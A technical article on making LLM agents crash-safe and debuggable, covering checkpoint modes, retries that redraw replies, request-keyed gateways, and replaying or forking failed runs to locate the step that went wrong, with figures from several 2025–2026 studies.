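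Forgetting to put a model call in a task can do damage even without a crash. When a node pauses for a person's answer, all of its code before the pause runs again when the answer arrives, as LangChain also warns. Suppose a node has the model draft a payment, pauses to show the draft to a manager, and sends the payment if the manager approves. After the manager approves, the node starts over, the model writes a second draft, and the code sends that draft without anyone having seen it. Drafting in a separate node or in a task prevents this.

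LangGraph lets the programmer choose how strictly it saves checkpoints, and the choices roughly match the older kinds of logging. In "sync" mode, it writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step is running, and LangChain warns of a small risk that a crash prevents the write. A payment could then go out before the model reply that requested it is saved. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash before then loses everything since the start. An agent that spends money should use "sync" mode.

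Some systems combine the two designs. LlamaIndex lets programmers take their own snapshots or plug in a runtime that records every step in a database. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs LangGraph agents on Temporal, and the programmer marks each node or task as an activity or as deterministic workflow code.

### When the answer arrives but the log misses it

Temporal records an activity as complete in the history only after its worker reports the result. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that finishes the function and crashes just before reporting. Nothing in the history shows that the work was done, so Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, but the activity itself may run several times.

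A worker crash can lose a model's reply during the call itself, as well as in the moment between receiving the reply and reporting it. If the worker dies 15 seconds into a 20-second call, the provider may still finish the reply and charge for it, even though no worker is left to receive it. Usually only the wasted charge matters, because a redraw after such a crash meets the conditions for a harmless one.

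The time limit, however, favours short replies, as do the timeouts described earlier. The OpenAI integration gives model calls 60 seconds by default, and Temporal's sample code sets 30, so a model that reasons for two minutes would fail on every attempt. Raising the limit makes Temporal slower to detect a dead worker. Heartbeats, regular signals that an activity is still making progress, avoid this trade-off because Temporal can stop waiting for a silent worker early and let a slow one finish.

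Losing a reply does real harm when part of it has already left the program. Temporal's integration can stream a reply to a user as the model writes it. If the attempt fails partway, the retry publishes a second reply after the unfinished one. The sample code describes the retry as "an independently sampled answer rather than a continuation" and prints a notice where the new text starts. The workflow receives only the reply from the attempt that succeeded.

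Suppose a customer reads "The parcel will arrive on Monday" just before the worker crashes, and the retry changes the day to Friday. If the screen replaces the old text without a notice, the customer may still expect Monday, while the agent's history contains only Friday. When the customer writes "that day works for me", the agent books Friday. *Handling Streaming Failures*, a guide from the AI platform company Gloo, warns that a plain retry can erase the visible text, duplicate it or silently replace it with a different answer.

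The output commit rule offers a remedy: save each piece of text before showing it. TanStack's *Resumable Streams*, documentation for a web programming library, describes a server that numbers each piece and writes it to an ordered log before delivery. A browser that reconnects sends the last number it received, and the server sends the rest from the log without running the model again. But if the server's own connection to the model breaks, the log contains only the beginning of the reply. To finish that reply faithfully, the model would have to continue from where the log ends, which many newer models no longer allow.

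It is worse if a tool starts before the log has the model's reply. This can happen with the OpenAI integration because OpenAI runs some tools on its own servers as part of the model call. Repeating a web search does little harm, but OpenAI can also call a company's own tool server this way, and the sample code sets the approval requirement to "never". If that server can make payments, one activity includes both the model's decision to pay and the payment. If the worker crashes before the activity reports, the log has neither, and the retry has the model decide again. The same risk exists when an agent program starts a tool as soon as the request appears in the stream, before the reply is complete.

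When to record can also depend on the step. AWS Lambda offers two settings for a program's steps. By default, the program starts a step without waiting for storage to confirm that the step has begun, and reruns the step if it is interrupted. With the other setting, the program waits for that confirmation before running the step's code, so a record of the start survives a crash. The default suits model calls, since repeating one is usually harmless. The stricter setting is safer for a payment to a service without idempotency keys, although someone still has to find out whether the payment went through.

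### One stored answer for each request

A gateway, a server that forwards requests to model providers, can close most of this gap for single calls. *Cloudflare's AI Platform* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), quoting the company's announcement, reports that Cloudflare's AI Gateway stores a streamed reply as the model produces it, even if the agent has stopped running. An agent that crashes partway through a call can reconnect and collect the reply without paying for it twice. The reply is still lost if the gateway or its connection to the provider fails.

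An agent that has lost its memory must still be able to identify a stored reply in order to collect it. The safest design gives each logical request an identifier before the first attempt and keeps it in the workflow's log. Temporal recommends building payment keys from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, because they stay the same across retries and differ between runs. The same combination would work for a model request. A gateway calls the model when it receives a new identifier. If it has already received the identifier, it returns the stored reply or, if the reply is unfinished, the part that exists so far and then the rest.

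Many systems instead cache replies under the text of the prompt, so every request with the same wording gets the same reply. *AI Gotchas*, a developer's notes on Cloudflare's tools, points out that "What is the weather?" and "Tell me today's weather" count as different requests. The opposite problem matters more for retries, because two requests with identical wording may be meant to get different answers.

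| Situation | Stored under the prompt | Stored under a request identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Connection drops and the client resends | Same reply | Same reply |
| Program draws five candidates from one prompt | Five copies of one reply | Five replies |
| Check rejects the reply and the program redraws | The rejected reply again | New reply, under a new identifier |
| Date in the prompt changes before the client resends | New reply | Same reply |

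In the earlier example of a loop with five tries, a model that was right 60% of the time ended with a right answer in 88% of cases and failed visibly in 0.3%. With a cache on the prompt, every try after the first returns the same text, so the loop ends with a right answer in only 60% of cases and fails visibly in 32%. Such a cache could also make an agent look perfectly consistent in a test that runs it ten times, because the later runs would repeat the first run's outputs.

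The last row of the table is a reason to store the prompt with the identifier. The gateway can then return an error if a known identifier arrives with a different prompt, as Stripe does when a payment's details change. *Repair or Resample?* applies this rule to replay, which reuses a recorded result only if both its position in the run and the content of the request match.

### Keeping a bad answer

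The log keeps wrong answers as well as right ones. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, replayed six recorded failures 20 times each without calling a model, and every replay reproduced its failure exactly. That is useful in testing, but in production it can stop an agent from recovering. Suppose the model returns a malformed payment request, the engine records it as a finished activity, and the workflow code crashes while parsing it. The engine restarts the agent, reads back the same malformed text and crashes again. Without the log, the restart would have requested a new reply, which would probably have been valid. Recording the reply has turned a transient fault, which Gray called a Heisenbug, into a repeatable one, which he called a Bohrbug.

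The programmer therefore has to write code that requests a new reply when a check rejects one. The check can run inside the activity and report an error if the reply fails, so that the engine's ordinary retry calls the model again. The history then shows the accepted reply as the activity's result but doesn't show the rejected one. It is usually better to run the check in the workflow and have the workflow request a new model call as a separate step, because the history then contains both replies and a replay reads them in the same order.

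The check on a model's reply has to give the same verdict on replay. A schema test does, but a flaky test or a second model that grades the reply may not. If the grader accepted a reply the first time and rejects it during replay, the workflow asks for another draft at the point where the history shows a payment, and the replay stops. The workflow therefore needs to log the grader's verdict too.

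Sometimes a bad reply is discovered only after the agent has built on it. *AgentRewind* (2026) handles this by returning to a chosen model call. It reads back every recorded reply and tool result before that point, restores the files it tracks, and makes a single real model call with the recorded messages. In Bob's case, a redraw at step 5 would safely replace a report that gave the wrong amount. A redraw at step 1 could pay Bob twice, because restoring files doesn't reverse a transfer.

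## Running a failed agent again to find the cause

The log that lets a workflow engine resume after a crash also lets a developer examine a failed run. For example, the agent that was adding euro prices to an online shop lost a reply at step 12, mixed two plans and left a sales report that crashes. A developer who finds the crash the next morning can run the agent again in three ways, depending on what they want to know.

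A replay runs the agent's code again but reads every model reply and tool result from the log. It shows what happened, such as what the prompt at step 12 contained, which files the agent had already changed, and what the tests printed. The outcome is the same every time, so a replay can't show what else the model might have written. It is still the right way to test a fix to the ordinary code around the model, such as a parser, because the replies stay fixed while the code changes.

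A fork reads the log up to a chosen step and calls the model afresh from there. Repeated forks give an estimate of how often the agent would go wrong from that point. If the agent mixes the two plans in three of 20 forks from step 12, the chance of that error from that step was somewhere around 15%, which can't be estimated from the log of a single run. *AgentStepper* (2026), an interactive debugger for coding agents, lets developers pause a run and edit it. Adding it to each of three existing agents took about 40 changed lines. Real tools run from the fork onward, so an agent that makes payments needs a simulated bank.

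Full re-runs start the task again with no recorded replies. They measure how often the agent fails now, which may differ from before because files, search results, permissions or the provider's model have changed. The documentation for *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, calls such a re-run "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

*Repair or Resample?* measured how often re-runs reproduced the original failure, using 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems at temperature zero. A full re-run reproduced it 68.0% of the time, and all three of three re-runs reproduced it only 41.4% of the time. Replaying the log up to a chosen point and running live from there raised those figures to 80.8% and 52.4%. Full re-runs turned at most 6.9% of the failures into successes within three attempts, so most re-runs that didn't repeat the original failure probably failed in some other way. A developer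 could easily end up investigating a different bug from the one reported.

Replay has a looser meaning in some agent research. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording a successful run and using a summary of it to guide later runs of similar tasks. The summary can be as specific as a list of clicks or as general as a procedure, and check functions stop the agent from straying too far. A large model might do the task once so that a small one can repeat it cheaply. This kind of replay doesn't explain why a run failed. Later runs also take place in a live environment that may have changed since the recording, and the paper lists robustness to such changes as an open problem.

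### Reproducing a rare failure

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n re-runs is 1 − 0.98^n, which reaches 95% at 149 runs. If a fix did nothing, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 149 runs, so 149 runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 2%. If the fix halved the rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 149 runs would be 22%.

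| Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Chance that 10 runs after a useless fix are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 2% | 149 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

Forking can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the shop agent mixes its plans in 4% of runs and half of those runs crash, so 2% of all runs crash this way. A fork from step 13, after the plans are mixed, crashes half the time, so five forks have a 97% chance of reproducing the crash at least once. But these forks can't test a fix meant to prevent the mixing, because it has already happened by step 13. Testing that fix requires more forks, from an earlier step.

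DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* says that when an agent goes wrong after an hour of work, the accumulated randomness makes the behaviour "nearly impossible to reproduce" from the beginning. It recommends forking from the step that misbehaved, applying a fix, and repeating until the run succeeds. DBOS sells a workflow engine that does this. Forking is sound advice, but stopping at the first success is not, because it amounts to retrying until an output passes, with an edit before each retry. If half of the unedited forks would succeed anyway, trying up to three useless fixes has an 87.5% chance of producing a success that looks like a repair.

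### An unlucky draw or a misread prompt

A failure followed by one successful re-run suggests that the task fails often, rather than that the fault was transient like Gray's Heisenbugs. Suppose a task fails either 2% or 50% of the time, and both rates seemed equally plausible beforehand. The probability of one failure followed by one success is about 2% if the rate is 2% (0.02 × 0.98), and 25% if the rate is 50% (0.5 × 0.5). The high rate is therefore about 13 times as likely as the low one. The success does little to offset the failure, which was itself evidence that failures are common.

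An agent can fail two out of three attempts at a task that it often gets right. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected failures for a benchmark in which models diagnose an agent's mistakes. Their agents did back-office work for a simulated retailer. After each of 124 clean failures, the agent tried the task twice more, and 78 counted as systematic because the agent had failed at least two of the three attempts. Canale and Soulis then restarted each of those 78 runs five times from the first irreversible action, and dropped 16 of them because the agent succeeded in at least two of the five restarts.

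*LLM debugging starts with retry-versus-rewrite triage*, a practitioner's note, proposes running the same input several times. If the failure comes and goes, the model probably understood the prompt and happened to sample a bad reply, so a retry is enough. If the failure recurs, the prompt allows a reading that the programmer didn't intend, and only a rewrite will help. With a recorded run, the developer can resend the exact input of one suspect call without repeating the steps before it. Five failures out of five put the failure rate above about 55%, with 95% confidence.

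Rerunning the agent works well as a test for failures that always recur, but intermittent failures can come from either the prompt or chance. Suppose a customer asks for delivery by "05/06", and the model correctly reads this as 5 June in 70% of replies but as 6 May in the rest. The ambiguous date in the prompt causes this failure, so the failed replies all contain the same wrong date, whereas failures due to chance tend to differ from one another. Rewording the date and repeating the call can confirm the cause. If 6 of 20 replies were wrong before the change and the error rate were still 30%, 20 correct replies in a row would occur less than once in a thousand times. Lowering the temperature, on models that still allow it, would only hide the ambiguity, since the rarer reading would mostly disappear.

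A failure can also recur because the agent lacks a capability it needs, which retrying can't supply. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, describe debugging a multi-agent system that had to find a paper linked at the bottom of a web article. They edited the instructions to send the browsing agent directly to the bottom of the page, but it scrolled down one screen and stopped because it had no tool for going to the end. After the team added that tool and repaired the handling of PDF files, instruction edits alone could solve three failures that they hadn't solved before.

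### Finding the step where it went wrong

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) formally defines the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest step where replacing the agent's action with the ideal one, then simulating the rest of the run again, turns failure into success. The definition assumes that someone knows the ideal action and that the new simulation always has the same outcome, but an agent that samples its actions may succeed in one simulation and fail in the next.

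Most early work had a model read the log instead of running a second simulation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people marked the responsible step, was about 14%. Doubtful labels explain part of this low accuracy. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and found the marked step doubtful in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

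Newer methods change a step and run the agent again. Ma and colleagues edit a plan or an instruction, re-run the agent three times from that point, and count their diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed. On three sets of failed runs, 15%, 16% and 35% of the edits met this standard, while 29% to 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. An edit that has no effect can also pass this test. If an agent has a 30% chance of recovering unaided from that point, at least two of three re-runs will succeed 22% of the time.

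*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) blames a step if any of three replacements for it leads to success. This best-of-3 test credits the replacement with any luck in the steps that follow. If a rerun had a 20% chance of succeeding without any fix, at least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time, so the test would blame a harmless step about half the time. The method blamed only one or two steps in most of the runs it repaired, which suggests that the failures studied rarely go away on a plain rerun. A bigger weakness is that on three of the four benchmarks, the paper used a model to predict the outcome of the changed run instead of running it.

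Some designs use only one re-run. *CUADebug* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, restarts the agent once from just before the step that people had marked as the root cause. Restarting without a diagnosis reached 13.89% task accuracy, so when a single restart succeeds after a diagnosis, it might have succeeded without one.

A single re-run can show that success was possible from a given step, but not that the edit caused the success or that the original action caused the failure. Averages over many failures can provide good evidence about a repair method. *Repair or Resample?* repaired 20.15% of its 536 failures with one targeted intervention each, while methods that regenerate the whole run repaired at most 6.9%. A gap that wide over so many cases is good evidence about the method, but it doesn't show which of the repaired runs would have recovered anyway.

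#### Redrawing with nothing changed

As a control, Shah's tool redraws the agent's action at a step many times without editing anything, and measures how often the outcome changes. But redrawing one step also redraws every later one. For example, if only step 6 of a ten-step run matters and the agent gets it wrong 40% of the time, redrawing step 2 makes 60% of failed runs succeed, because the agent gets another chance at step 6. Redrawing step 6 also makes 60% succeed, and redrawing step 7 makes none succeed. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference.

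This rule picks out step 6 in the example, as it did in Shah's tests on small artificial models with a known answer. In a real run, the agent may have a 5% chance of recovering even near the end. Ten re-runs per step would usually miss that chance and 200 would detect it, so the blamed step could move later just because the developer did more re-runs. Shah also offers a method for failures that need two mistakes together. Correcting either mistake rescues the run, so each looks fully responsible, and the method splits the blame between them.

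Canale and Soulis compare an edit with a placebo. They restore the simulated retailer to its state before the chosen step, carry out the replacement action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though none of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The averages are convincing, but five runs on each side are too few to tell much about a single failure. If the edit had no effect, three successes against none would still occur about 8% of the time.

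#### Following the chance of success through a run

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent from many points along failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. A run might have a 60% chance of success at step 10 and a 10% chance at step 11, which places the failure at step 11. One of their two agents, an open model, attempted each of 150 SWE-bench tasks eight times, and they tested 47 of its failed runs this way. They began with eight continuations at each of a series of points, added more where the success rate seemed to fall, and used up to 32 on either side of the largest drop, for an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

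Four frontier models then read the same logs and marked the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and two of the models found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. The 66% is probably somewhat too high, because with 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, a real fall from 60% to 40% would look like no fall about one time in six. That can't explain most of the mismatch between the marked steps and the measured drops, though. Restarting from the models' marked steps also did worse than the plain policy it was meant to improve, whereas restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 44% to 57%.

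Often no single step was decisive. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop makes up at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success, and erosion otherwise. Of the 162 steps the models marked, 109 were in runs that eroded. The failures came from tasks the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and only 21 of the 150 tasks were in that range. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of success is near zero from the start, so it can't fall much further.

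Even 331 continuations left some doubt. Only 13 of the 47 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of the largest drop, and telling a 60% chance of success from a 30% one takes about 40 on each side, according to the kind of sample-size formula used to compare agents. A developer investigating a single failure can use fewer with a binary search, forking ten times from the middle of the run, then ten times from the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. For a 60-step run, that takes about 60 forks. This method finds a sudden drop reasonably well but misses a gradual decline, and an unusual result from an early set of ten forks can send the search into the wrong half.

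### What the log has to contain

Running a failed agent again requires a log detailed enough to rebuild the run. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published logs of earlier failure studies because messages between agents were not enough to restore the agents' state, so they had to collect new failures and save a checkpoint at every step. Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container and compared each result with the log, after masking details that normally vary, such as timestamps and temporary file names. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed each time.

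To rerun a failed agent, a developer needs at least a record of the exact text sent to the model, the model version that answered, the settings, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the time of each. Saving the prompt template instead of the final text loses the date, the summary of older messages and anything else the program inserted. *Taxonomy of Nondeterminism in Agentic Systems*, an anonymous reference page, adds to this list inputs that programs read without anyone noticing, such as feature flags and user permissions.

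Retries belong in the log too, since a recorded timeout at step 12 would have explained the shop agent's sudden change of plan.

Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes errors found in checking 2,957 recorded runs of agents on simulated financial tasks. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Claude models, but the program had never sent that setting. When the program couldn't find a decision in a reply, it recorded a default one, and the log didn't mark which decisions were defaults. For cases whose decision varied between runs, the program had rewritten the logs with empty tool results, which removed the evidence where it was most useful. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings requested and those actually sent, and keeping the raw reply alongside the program's interpretation of it.

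How much detail a log needs depends on what someone will later compare. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It made the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. When a trade had a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but one also called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. A log of final decisions would show three identical runs. Logging the tool names would reveal the difference, but nobody could explain it without the arguments and results.

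A developer can also freeze the tools, so that each call in a fork or re-run returns its recorded result and any change must come from the model. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the log. Khatchadourian advises deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

A complete log may still lack the reason for a decision. Claude Opus 5.5 can always reason before it answers, and the API returns that reasoning in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the text of these blocks is empty by default, and the short notes the model writes between tool calls now arrive in the same form. A display setting restores the notes, but not for runs that have already happened. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning may lead to a refusal. The developer of the shop agent can store the block from step 12 and send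 it back to the API, but can't read it to learn why the plan changed.

The blocks also limit which forks are possible. The API not only ties them to a model but can also check that the system prompt, the tool definitions and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is meant to hinder distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output, because a user could otherwise edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, so the same fork can work for one team and fail for another.

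By default, a mismatch produces an error, and Anthropic says that sending the same request again won't fix it. The client can instead ask the API to drop the affected blocks, and the model then continues without that reasoning. The table shows how this affects a fork of an Opus 5.5 run on an account where the check applies.

| Change made in the fork | Earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| None, only a new draw | Kept |
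| New message added at the end | Kept |
| Reworded system prompt | Error, or all of it dropped |
| Edited tool definition | Error, or all of it dropped |
| Corrected tool result from five steps back, later steps kept | Error, or everything after the correction dropped |
| Switch to Claude Opus 5 | Dropped without an error |

Unedited forks, the kind that Shah and Shen and colleagues rely on, should still work, although Shen's team tested only open models and ran the one described above with its reasoning mode switched off. Editing the prompt before forking, the most natural experiment, causes trouble. Suppose the developer suspects that a clearer instruction in the system prompt would have kept the shop agent to its original plan. They reword the prompt, fork at step 12 and get an error. If they let the API drop the blocks, the model sees the new instruction but loses its reasoning from the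 first eleven steps. If the agent then sticks to the plan, either change could be responsible.

To compare the old and new instructions fairly, the developer strips every reasoning block from the recorded history, forks several times with each instruction, and compares the failure rates. The results apply to an agent without its earlier reasoning, which may behave differently from the one that failed. Adding the instruction as a new message at step 12 keeps the reasoning but tests an instruction that arrives late. Running the whole task again with the new prompt avoids both problems but takes many more runs if the failure is rare.

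Someone else may not be able to run the same fork. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. If a customer sends the log of a failed run to the company that built the agent, and the company forks it from its own unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and returns a normal reply.
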